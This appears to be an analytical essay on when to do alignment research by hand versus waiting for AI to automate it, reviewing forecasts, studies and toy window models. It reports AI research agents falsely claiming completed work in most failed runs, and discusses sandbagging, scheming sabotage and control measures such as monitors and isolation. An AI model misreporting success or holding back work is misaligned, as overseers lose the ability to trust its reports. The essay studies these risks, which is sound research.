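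Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens without such a number. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. In one, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute asked how language models' personas are structured and how far people can control them. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented chips to answer each question. The original authors then graded the agent's papers.

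The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and the only technical fault they couldn't fix was a bug in the software that ran them. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, close to the authors' own, but tested them on small or hand-picked data and abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

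An AI reviewer inside the set-up repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI can judge research better than it can produce it, developers could train agents against such a reviewer. But they can't tell whether this reviewer recognises good work, because it was never given any.

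Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. The agents also ran on a model that is no longer Anthropic's strongest. But a rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all of the same failures, and more recent work supports the same conclusion. *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark published in October 2026, has agents write a follow-up to an existing paper in a direction chosen by a scientist. The agents readily produced work that looked like a follow-up paper, but none of it met the scientists' conditions.

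Agents can also report success when they have failed. The 2026 survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a test with 97 complete scientific workflows. The best systems finished 20. In one of the set-ups, about three quarters of the failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. If the best systems followed that pattern, their users would receive 20 finished workflows and about 58 false claims of success. The survey notes that these tests used older models.

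*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that research agents could produce errors nobody detects, even if the agents are honest. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. Copies of one model may also share blind spots, so many experiments run by those copies could look like independent evidence when they aren't. In most sciences, a later experiment would expose such mistakes, but the paper argues that people can't safely wait for that when making the most important judgement, whether to use the next model. On this argument, AI could soon run most of an audit, but deciding how far to trust a clean result would stay hard to hand over.

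Carlsmith is more hopeful. He thinks agents that can do empirical work could run huge numbers of experiments on how to check research, including how well an AI's good behaviour on easily judged tasks carries over to tasks that are harder to judge. He expects the results to help people automate conceptual alignment research. His plan requires time and agents that are not secretly holding back their best work.

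### Which research speeds up first?

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026), David Africa of the AI Security Institute expected AI to do nearly all well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months. That includes running a standard set of tests on a new model or implementing a published method. He did not expect AI to take over deciding which research directions matter, or turning vague worries into precise questions, within 18 months. An example of the latter is defining deceptive alignment well enough to write a trustworthy test for it. He thought AI might make people about twice as productive at formulating such questions by suggesting options for them to judge.

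Africa then became one of the experts who graded the agents' papers for Kirgis and colleagues. The agents showed strong engineering and poor judgement, which fits his forecast so far, but the 18 months it covers don't end until September 2027.

AI might speed up capabilities research before safety research, so the order in which it speeds up research areas matters as well as the dates. In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, Jan Wehner forecast the order in which AI would make ten research areas progress ten times faster than today. He expected most capabilities areas to reach that speed before safety research does.

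Wehner scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors and took a weighted average. The two factors with the highest weight, which was equal, were how clear the feedback is and how far progress depends on labour rather than computing power. The others were the length of tasks, the balance between routine engineering and new insight, the available training data, the risk that a scheming AI would sabotage the work, and companies' incentive to automate it.

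| Research area | Type | Clear feedback | Limited by labour, not computing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software around agents | Capabilities | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Training efficiency | Capabilities | 9.1 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Training data | Capabilities | 6.0 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Post-training | Capabilities | 7.4 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Safety | 3.6 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| AI control | Safety | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
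| Interpretability | Safety | 3.9 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Pre-training algorithms | Capabilities | 7.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Supervising stronger AI | Safety | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.4 | 10.0 | 4.0 |

The capabilities areas average 6.45 and the safety areas 5.21. Among the safety areas, those closest to ready-to-use tools rank highest and theory ranks lowest. Theory needs almost no computing power, so extra AI labour would help it a great deal, but people can rarely tell whether theoretical work is making progress.

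Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and asked readers to take it lightly. The scores blend his own judgement with ratings from three chatbots, and he was unsure of the weights. The order of the two averages is fairly robust to the weight on computing power, the main factor that favours safety research. That weight would have to rise from 2.5 to about 5.4, with the others unchanged, to reverse the order. Changes to the scores could matter more. The model also leaves out human bottlenecks, how easily people can divide up the work, and researchers moving between fields. A commenter pointed out that all the capabilities areas belong to the current way of building language models, and that inventing a new way would take more insight. Wehner agreed that a new approach would make the forecast much less relevant.

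Other forecasters disagree about individual fields. *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?*, a rough ranking by someone new to AI safety, gives interpretability full marks for feedback, because researchers can quickly see whether changing a model's activations changes its output. Wehner gave it 3.9 out of 10. The two forecasters may have different kinds of interpretability in mind, since a steering experiment like this is much easier to score than a full explanation of a network. A commenter on the ranking expected every field to be automated at about the same time, once AI has a general ability to explore open questions. If so, there is very little to gain from choosing a project because AI will be slow to do it.

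### What to do by hand now

Erik Jenner, an alignment researcher, worried that it was too early for him to be studying interpretability and ways to detect unusual behaviour inside a network. Future AI looked well suited to doing part of this work, and people might not need the results to use the first such AI safely. If both were true, it would be better to wait until AI could speed the work up.

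He suggested two kinds of work to do now instead. One was developing less speculative techniques for using the first automated researchers safely, such as control evaluations, in which people test whether their safeguards would stop a model that was trying to cause harm. The other was work that AI will be slow to take over and that later systems will need. The best such projects would also make possible other work that AI can do. For instance, people might struggle to get AI to decide what counts as a good explanation of a network, but once they had a definition, AI could search for explanations that met it.

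On this argument, techniques that are close to ready and some of the most basic questions are worth working on now, while much of the work in between can wait. That is awkward for DeepMind's interpretability team, whose projects mostly aim to be useful in a few years. But the argument holds only if there is time later, before AI becomes dangerous, to do the postponed work.

Jenner raised two objections himself. First, conceptual research is hard to do without experiments to guide it, so people may need to run some now, even ones that AI could run later. But they would probably choose different experiments, and fewer of them, if their main aim were to develop concepts. Second, he didn't trust his own forecasts of what AI would automate first. He concluded that the mix of research should shift somewhat towards these two groups, but not look extremely different from what people would choose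 if they ignored automation. That seems about right, given how much the forecasts above disagree.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research expects that once AI systems are as good at safety research as the best people, their methods will replace nearly everything that people built by hand. He still wants people to do this preparation, because each generation of models should help make the next one safer straight away. If the tools are missing when a capable model arrives, months of its help are lost and its successor is less safe than it could have been. He thinks a period of three months to three years might largely decide how AI turns out, and that preparation would give people more time to make decisions during it.

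He separates automating a research process that people have designed from automating the research itself. At the time, he thought AI was ready for much of the first but not the second. He wants systems for writing tests, attacking models and training monitors that work better as soon as someone plugs in a new model. He also wants people to write detailed research proposals in advance, find measures that agents can't easily game, and look for safety methods that improve predictably as a company spends more on computing.

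Some of this would help even if there were no window. Anthropic has released the code for its automated researchers, which ran on an existing model. A company that already had the system running and several good benchmarks for a fault could have candidate fixes within two days of finding that fault in a new model.

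## How should the balance shift as the automation window shrinks?

How much alignment research people should do by hand now depends on how much time AI will later have to automate it. A window of several years would make most of today's manual work unnecessary, while no window would make it essential. The cases in between are hard to judge by intuition, so it helps to put numbers on them.

### A model of the window

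This model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. People work on alignment for T years before the automation window opens. The window lasts W years, during which AI multiplies the speed of alignment research by m. A project has a lead time of L years, which is how long people would take to finish it without AI, and it is useless until someone finishes it.

If people start the project now, it will have had T + mW years of work by the time the window closes. If they leave it to AI, it will have had mW years. Present work is decisive when the first total is enough to finish the project and the second is not, which happens when

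(L − T)/m ≤ W < L/m.

In a shorter window the project fails despite the early start. In a longer one, AI finishes it without any help.

Suppose people have two years before the window opens (T = 2) and AI then works ten times as fast as they do (m = 10). If a tool takes people one year to build, they can finish it before the window opens. AI could build the same tool from scratch in a tenth of a year, so the early work is decisive only if the window lasts less than about five weeks. If a science project takes people eight years, they can do the first two years of work before the window opens. AI then needs 0.6 years for the other six, compared with 0.8 years for the whole project, so the early work is decisive if the window lasts about 7 to 10 months.

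| Lead time | Window needed after an early start | Window needed by AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | None | 1.2 months |
| 2 years | None | 2.4 months |
| 3 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months |
| 5 years | 3.6 months | 6 months |
| 8 years | 7.2 months | 9.6 months |
| 12 years | 12 months | 14.4 months |

Early work is decisive when the window falls between the two figures in a project's row. For every project of two years or more, those figures are 2.4 months apart, because AI takes that long to do two years of human work. An early start therefore saves as much time on a three-year project as on a twelve-year one, but the longer project needs a much longer window for that saving to matter.

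With no window, a project generally has to satisfy L ≤ T to be useful, so "ready" means finished before the dangerous system arrives. People could get some use out of a half-built monitor, but a theory that is a month from completion and still missing a step is worth almost nothing.

Suppose that, if finished in time, the tool would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points and the science would reduce it by 20. The value of working on either one today is its reduction multiplied by the chance of a window in which that work is decisive.

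| Expectation | Chance of a window under five weeks | Chance of a window of 7–10 months | Value of the tool | Value of the science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer windows | 20% | 15% | 1 point | 3 points |
| Shorter windows | 60% | 3% | 3 points | 0.6 points |

The first column of chances includes the chance of no window. The science does four times as much good as the tool, so it is the better choice whenever its range of windows is more than a quarter as likely as the tool's. In the first row there is also a 65% chance that neither piece of early work matters, mostly because AI would do both.

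People who expect a long window can save a lot of effort by waiting. *You should delay engineering-heavy research* compares this to the "wait calculation" in space travel, in which a probe launched towards Alpha Centauri in 2025 would probably arrive after one launched in 2040 with better engines. The post includes a New Year's resolution not to start a bigger project without a clear reason to do it now. In the window model, AI could do a year's work on the tool in five weeks if people waited. The possibility of dangerous AI arriving without warning is a clear reason not to wait, because there would then be no later period in which AI could do the work faster.

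Nobody knows in advance how long a science project will take. If the lead time is equally likely to be anything from 4 to 12 years, early work could be decisive for an automation window of any length from 2.4 to 14.4 months, but the chance that it is decisive for a given length is at most one in four. This assumes the project eventually succeeds, and several lines of foundational research have not succeeded yet.

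### What early work teaches people

The model so far adds human and AI research together. In *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025), Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel objects to planning this way. He had heard people say that most of the important safety work will happen at "crunch time", just before AI becomes dangerous, so present work is marginal. He thinks many advocates of a pause in AI development make a similar assumption, because they expect research to go faster later.

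In his multiplicative model, people gradually become managers of AI researchers. Progress depends on how well they can direct the AI's work and judge the results, so the more people understand, the more they get out of the AI. He suggests that research experience gained today could be worth ten times as much at crunch time. He says the models are highly simplified.

Suppose two years of work on the science project teach people enough to raise m from 10 to 15 on that project. AI then needs about 5 months to finish the remaining six years of work. Without the early work, m would still be 10 and AI would need 9.6 months to do the whole project. The early work now determines whether the project gets finished in windows from about 5 months to nearly 10, a range twice as wide as before. If all window lengths in that range are equally likely, the value of the early work doubles.

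*Could we automate AI alignment research* uses Amdahl's law, from computing, to explain why human work limits m. If AI does a share p of the work and does it s times faster, the whole project goes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. If people still do 10% of the work, m cannot exceed 10, however fast the AI is. If they do 6.7%, the limit is 15. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, hoped for automated researchers that could do thousands of years of work every week. Doing a thousand years of work in a week is a speed-up of 52,000, which would require people to do at most one week of work for every thousand person-years.

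A person who understands a subject well can check results faster, which reduces the share of the work left to humans. One commenter on Gietelink Oldenziel's post reported that language models were useful only for questions the commenter could almost answer already. On other questions, the models usually gave a series of convincing wrong answers first.

But people could also reduce their share of the checking by building better tools for it. Another commenter doubted that a shortage of expert supervisors would hold research back for long, and thought the bigger obstacle would be that companies couldn't safely use their most powerful models at all. The remedy would be scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI more capable than they are, such as monitoring its reasoning, formally verifying its code or having AIs debate each other. Better oversight would also ease the shortage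 of supervisors.

If oversight tools raise m to 15 for every project in the model, AI could do the whole eight-year science project in 6.4 months, even if no one had started it. Two years spent on the science itself would shorten this to 4.8 months, but only for that project. Someone who is unsure which science will matter has a good reason to prefer the oversight tools.

The commenter had said that oversight lets companies use more powerful models for the same chance of catastrophe. A sceptic replied that this means nothing, because no one can measure that chance without more fundamental science. The commenter then suggested a different standard, that the safety team should be equally worried by both plans. This seems good enough for choosing between two ways of running AI researchers. The sceptic's objection is stronger when a company must decide whether either plan is safe enough, since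 nobody knows how often audits miss natural faults.

The commenter's list of what to do before crunch time is close to Erik Jenner's and leaves room for foundational research. It gives the theory pursued by the Alignment Research Center as an example of a problem that a few years of hard work could make easy to accelerate.

### Handing over unfinished work

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues that even hopelessly incomplete research can be useful, because people could use it to direct AIs' research towards a problem. Without it, they would have to rely more on the AIs' judgement about what to study. He thinks this applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory. On this view, people should make as much partial progress as they can, even on work that would take decades to finish.

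The handover works only if someone has AI continue the research. Nikola Jurkovic, in a reply to Nesov, expected company leaders to decide what their AI researchers work on. Theorists would then need to convince those leaders that their research is worth pursuing, and to gain the credentials to supervise it. John Wentworth disagreed because companies sell access to models nearly as good as their best, which independent researchers could use directly. Lucas Teixeira answered that companies would keep more of their computing power for their own research once AI could do it. Thane Ruthenis added that they might stop selling their best models altogether. If progress became fast enough, a public model 90 days behind the best one might trail it by as much as GPT-2 trailed GPT-4.

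Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory is better than nothing but thought that short timelines make such research less useful, probably by a factor of ten. He argued that theory takes time away from monitoring and policy, and that an unfinished theory could point AI in the wrong direction. He also suspected motivated reasoning, since researchers who love theory would welcome an argument for continuing it.

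In the first row of the table, cutting the science's effect from 20 points to 2 would reduce its value from 3 points to 0.3, well below the tool's 1 point. A cut that large is probably too much, because the model already discounts the science for windows that are too short. But if an unfinished theory does misdirect AI, m for that project falls, and early work could leave it further behind.

The argument also has little force in the no-warning scenario, because AI systems capable of research may not arrive in time to carry out an unfinished agenda.

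### Research that takes years in sequence

AI might speed up some research much less than the rest. Nate Soares, who led the 2015 work on corrigibility, argues that alignment includes a lot of serial research, where each step has to wait for the one before. In his toy example, aligning AI takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in chunks of five years each. The other 100 are four chunks that can run at the same time, but each takes 25 years however many researchers join. If dangerous AI is 26 years away and someone brings it forward by two years, only 24 years remain and the project fails, even if doing so gets all 900 parallel years done.

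He bases this on the history of mathematics and physics. Fields often build on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation, trained in those concepts but young enough to rethink them, comes up with better ones. If alignment needs three rounds of this, he doubts anyone could fit them into five years. He expects studies of how existing models behave to be the easiest work to divide up, and work that needs a new theory to be the hardest.

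By Amdahl's law, AI can only double the speed of a science project (m = 2) if half the work has to stay at human speed. With the other numbers unchanged, early work then determines whether the project gets finished in windows of 3 to 4 years. Two years of early work now shorten the window needed by a year, compared with 2.4 months before. A window of less than three years is too short to finish the project either way. One of Soares's 25-year chunks would need at least 11.5 years of window after the same early start, so on his figures, delaying dangerous AI helps far more than starting early.

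Some readers of his argument pointed out that nearly all his examples were mathematical and that engineering is much easier to divide among many people, as wartime research shows. The reply was that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem because nobody knows in principle what a solution would involve. Another reader noted that people often can't tell which research is serial until they have tried it.

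Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), also counts serial depth as a reason to start early, but he is least certain of this factor. The business examples he found suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most, far less than Soares's 25 years, though neither figure comes from alignment research. Soares picked some of the deepest theories in science, while people working on a business project usually know what they are trying to build.

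AI might also shorten the sequence in ways that people can't. It does not need a generation to train a successor, and a new model could be less attached to an old framework than a professor is. But it learns from what people have written, so it could start with the same wrong concepts. If checking each round takes people a year, faster AI won't shorten that year.

Early work could be most valuable if it made a serial problem parallel. Suppose two years of human work produce a definition so clear that AI can do the remaining six years ten times faster, whereas without it AI would do all eight years only twice as fast. The project then needs a window of 7.2 months with the early work and four years without it. The early work would make the difference for any window between those lengths, a range wide enough that it could outweigh almost any doubt about the timing. But this requires a problem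 that two years of work would change in this way, and the search for a workable definition of corrigibility has already gone on for over a decade.

### Tools that lengthen the window

When the window closes depends partly on people's defences. *AI for AI safety* points out that better countermeasures widen the zone Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot". Monitoring that detects sabotage, or isolation that a capable agent can't escape, could therefore give AI researchers more time to work safely.

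A year of human work on the science is worth 1/m years of the automation window, or about five weeks at m = 10. In that case, if a year spent on a tool lengthens the window by more than five weeks, it does more to finish the science than a year spent on the science itself.

Suppose a tool takes one year to build and adds three months to the window. If a team with two years spends both on the science, it then needs a window of 7.2 months to finish. If it spends one year on the tool and one on the science, it needs 8.4 months, but the tool adds three, so the original window has to last only 5.4 months. The team has done less science in advance but is more likely to finish it. When m is 2, a year of science reduces the window needed by six months, so a tool has to add more than six months to be the better use of the year.

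Ready tools can also reduce how much of the window is wasted. A pause like OpenAI's after the July 2026 breach would stop AI researchers too if it came inside the window, and at m = 10 each week of the pause would mean ten fewer weeks of research. Companies that already had isolated environments and working monitors would probably lose fewer weeks.

A tool might even create a window where none existed. If the first AI able to do the research is already dangerous, as on the "warned but rushed" path, people can't use it safely without strong controls. With those controls, they might get some months of work out of it. Carlsmith's outline of this strategy begins with getting into the window, or creating it, and then staying there as long as possible.

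He also warns that spending time in the zone is frightening, because the AI may lack dangerous options only while the countermeasures hold. If people wrongly trusted a tool, they would think the window was still open after it had closed. The window ends for everyone when any developer's system becomes dangerous, so a company that keeps its tool to itself may gain very little. The tool would also have to keep working as AI gets better at defeating it.

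Companies could lengthen the window by slowing down instead of building better defences. Carlsmith argues that if people can hold AI back only for a limited time, they should do it inside the zone, where AI can use the time for research. But he isn't sure the amount of restraint is fixed. Early pauses could give companies and governments practice that makes later ones easier, and plans to race ahead and brake at the last moment "justifiably invite skepticism".

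### Diminishing returns

The window model treats every project as either finished or useless, but real research has easier and harder parts, and the first year of work on a neglected problem usually achieves more than the twentieth. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) argues that these diminishing returns favour preparing for AI that comes soon. If it comes late, many more people will have worked on the problem, so each extra year of work adds less.

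He assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the effort. An extra unit of work is then worth about 1/x, where x is all the work the problem will ever receive before people need the answer. He compared "soon", within 20 years, with "later", 20 to 70 years away, using this formula:

value(soon)/value(later) = p(soon)/p(later) × n(soon)/n(later) × r(later)/r(soon)

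Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant present work would be in it and r is the total work done in it. The median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were ratios of 0.22 for p, 1.5 for n and 10 for r. By these estimates, work aimed at the soon case is about 3.3 times as valuable, even though the researchers thought that case less than a quarter as likely.

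A second version, which gave a different answer, assumed that work attracts more work, so a 1% increase in all the work done so far also makes later totals 1% larger. The comparison then depends on how much work each case has already had. The median ratio for that was 3, which gave 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work for the later case was about 1.5 times as valuable as work for the earlier one. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two versions and warned that another person's estimates could reverse the answer.

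His logarithm also applies to windows of different lengths. With T = 2 and m = 10, alignment gets 2 years of work if there is no window, 9 if the window lasts about eight months and 22 if it lasts two years. An extra year of general alignment work is worth 4.5 times as much without a window as with an eight-month one, and 11 times as much as with a two-year one. Under this assumption, the no-window case deserves as much attention as the eight-month case even if it is only 22% as likely.

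Diminishing returns also make it a mistake to put all effort into one kind of work. If the benefit of each kind rises with the logarithm of the effort, effort should be divided in proportion to each kind's value. In the longer-windows row of the table, tools are worth 1 point and science 3, so tools should get 25% of the effort and science 75%. In the shorter-windows row, tools are worth 3 points and science 0.6, so tools should get 83%. These shares are for the whole field, so the next researcher should join whichever kind is furthest below its share.

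The second version of Cotton-Barratt's model favours work that attracts more researchers, as did Ord. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, because people couldn't yet see the problem clearly. He thought training people and building the field might be worth ten times as much. But he was planning for AI 25 to 35 years away. A team that might face a dangerous system in two years has less time for new recruits to become useful, and it can already see most of the models it will have to deal with.

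The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* estimates how much timing matters by comparing the best schedule for safety spending with a constant rate. For a problem of medium difficulty, the best schedule does at least 39.3% better if the median date for advanced AI is 2030, and 12.0% better if it is 2050. For a hard problem, the gains are 12.3% and 1.55%. These figures depend on a model that handles research by other people poorly, and they concern the timing of spending rather than the choice between ready-to-use techniques and foundational science.

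Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) warns against assuming that early AI is always the more important case. It weighs each possible arrival date by multiplying its probability by how much difference people could make if AI arrived then. If dangerous AI arrives without warning, that difference depends heavily on whether ready-to-use techniques work on it. If they don't, having less competing work is no advantage.

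### When nobody knows the length

The two rows of chances in the earlier table were picked by hand. Another way to represent uncertainty is to assume that the window is equally likely to close in any week, however long it has been open, and vary its average length. The table below uses the same tool and science project as before.

| Average window | Chance it is under five weeks | Chance it is 7–10 months | Value of the tool | Value of the science |
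|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 63% | 0.2% | 3.2 points | 0.04 points |
| 3 months | 33% | 5% | 1.6 points | 1.0 point |
| 6 months | 18% | 10% | 0.9 points | 2.0 points |
| 1 year | 10% | 10% | 0.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 3 years | 3% | 5% | 0.2 points | 1.1 points |

Ready-to-use techniques and foundational science are equally valuable when the automation window averages a little under four months. As windows get longer, the science gains value only up to a point, because AI starts to finish it alone. The techniques lose value throughout, but they keep some even when the average is three years, because any single window could still be very short.

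The tool gains much more if there is also a chance that no window opens at all. With an average window of a year and a 30% chance of none, the tool is worth 1.8 points and the science 1.4. The two are worth the same when the chance of no window is about 23%, so people who expect an ordinary window to last a year can still reasonably favour the tool if they put that chance any higher.

### How long might the window be?

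AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the most detailed public forecast of this period. It covers progress from an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff, to superintelligence. In this forecast, an AI is superintelligent when, at virtually all cognitive tasks, its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional.

With the settings preferred by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gave a 26% chance that this would take less than a year and a 43% chance that it would take less than three. He then raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on making chips and on the wider economy, and because companies with plenty of AI labour could shift to research that needs less computing power. The group acknowledges that most of the numbers in the model are guesses.

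The automation window should be shorter than this whole period. It opens later because an AI that writes all the code may still be poor at choosing research directions, a skill the group calls research taste and treats as a separate stage. It closes earlier because an AI could do severe harm before it became superintelligent. Lifland's figures therefore imply a more than 30% chance, possibly much more, that the window lasts less than a year.

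How much more depends on what fraction of the period the window fills, which nobody has measured. Suppose the window fills a quarter of the period and chances are spread evenly within each of Lifland's ranges. A window under five weeks then means a period of less than five months, which has a 12% chance. A window of 7 to 10 months means a period of about 2.4 to 3.2 years, which has about an 11% chance. The tool would be worth 0.6 points and the science 2.2. They would be equal if the chance of no window at all were 24%.

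If the automation window fills only a tenth of the period, there is a 30% chance that it lasts under five weeks, and the tool is worth 1.5 points. The science would match that if there were a 7.5% chance of the period lasting six to eight years. Lifland's two figures don't give that chance, but 7.5% isn't absurd, since he leaves 40% for all periods longer than three years.

Windows of medium length may also be less common than these calculations assume. In the model, progress is fastest when each improvement in research taste brings the next one sooner, as it did in 38% of simulations. In the median case, if only taste improves, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the last. The window is likely to be too short for long science projects in the first case, and may be so long in the second that AI could do them alone. The group's newer model gives less extreme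 results than its earlier one, partly because it includes growth in computing power.

Dates are uncertain too, and they determine T. Lifland's median forecast for the Automated Coder was mid-2032, with a one in ten chance of it arriving by mid-2027. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier. The eight-year science project needs a window of only 3.6 months if people have five years beforehand instead of two, and 8.4 months if they have one year.

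METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives roughly the same date as the AI Futures model but shows that the date depends heavily on assumptions. Changing one setting in the AI Futures model, for how quickly AI's ability to do longer tasks speeds up, can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's model doesn't separate research taste from software engineering, so it predicts when automation will come but not how fast AI will improve afterwards. Its agreement with the AI Futures date is therefore no evidence about how long the automation window will last. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord thinks there isn't enough evidence to settle on a date and that people should work together to plan a varied portfolio of work.

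The speed of capabilities research matters as much as the speed of alignment research. Suppose that when the window opens, AI is six years of capabilities research away from being dangerous, at today's pace. If AI speeds up capabilities research twentyfold, the window lasts 3.6 months. With m = 10, alignment gets three years of research in that time. Together with the two years that people did beforehand, that makes five, too few for the eight-year project. If AI also sped up alignment research twentyfold, alignment would get six years, just enough to finish the project.

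A short window isn't a problem in itself if alignment speeds up as much as capabilities do. Teixeira made a version of this point when he said that their relative speed is what counts. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* presents evidence that automation will probably speed up capability research much more than alignment research, and that the doubling times of AI progress could shrink. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to expect such a gap, which is that so much alignment research consists of tasks with no clear test of success. An AI could appear to do those tasks ten times faster while the real speedup, m, was much lower.

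Geoffrey Irving, one of their co-authors and now chief scientist at Resolution, a new research organisation, thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. According to Tom Reed's summary of a 2026 interview with him, Irving is most uncertain about whether AI will stay much better at tasks with easily checked answers than at ones that need judgement. Irving wants AI development to slow down now and research to cover a much broader range of theoretical and empirical work.

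If AI keeps that pattern, tools and science will have different automation windows. Suppose AI can build tools 18 months before it becomes dangerous but can do theory only in the last three months. It would then have plenty of time to build the one-year tool, which would take it five weeks. The eight-year theory would get two years of work from people and the equivalent of 2.5 from AI, so it would remain unfinished even with an early start. Early work would be decisive only for theory projects with lead times between 2.5 and 4.5 years.
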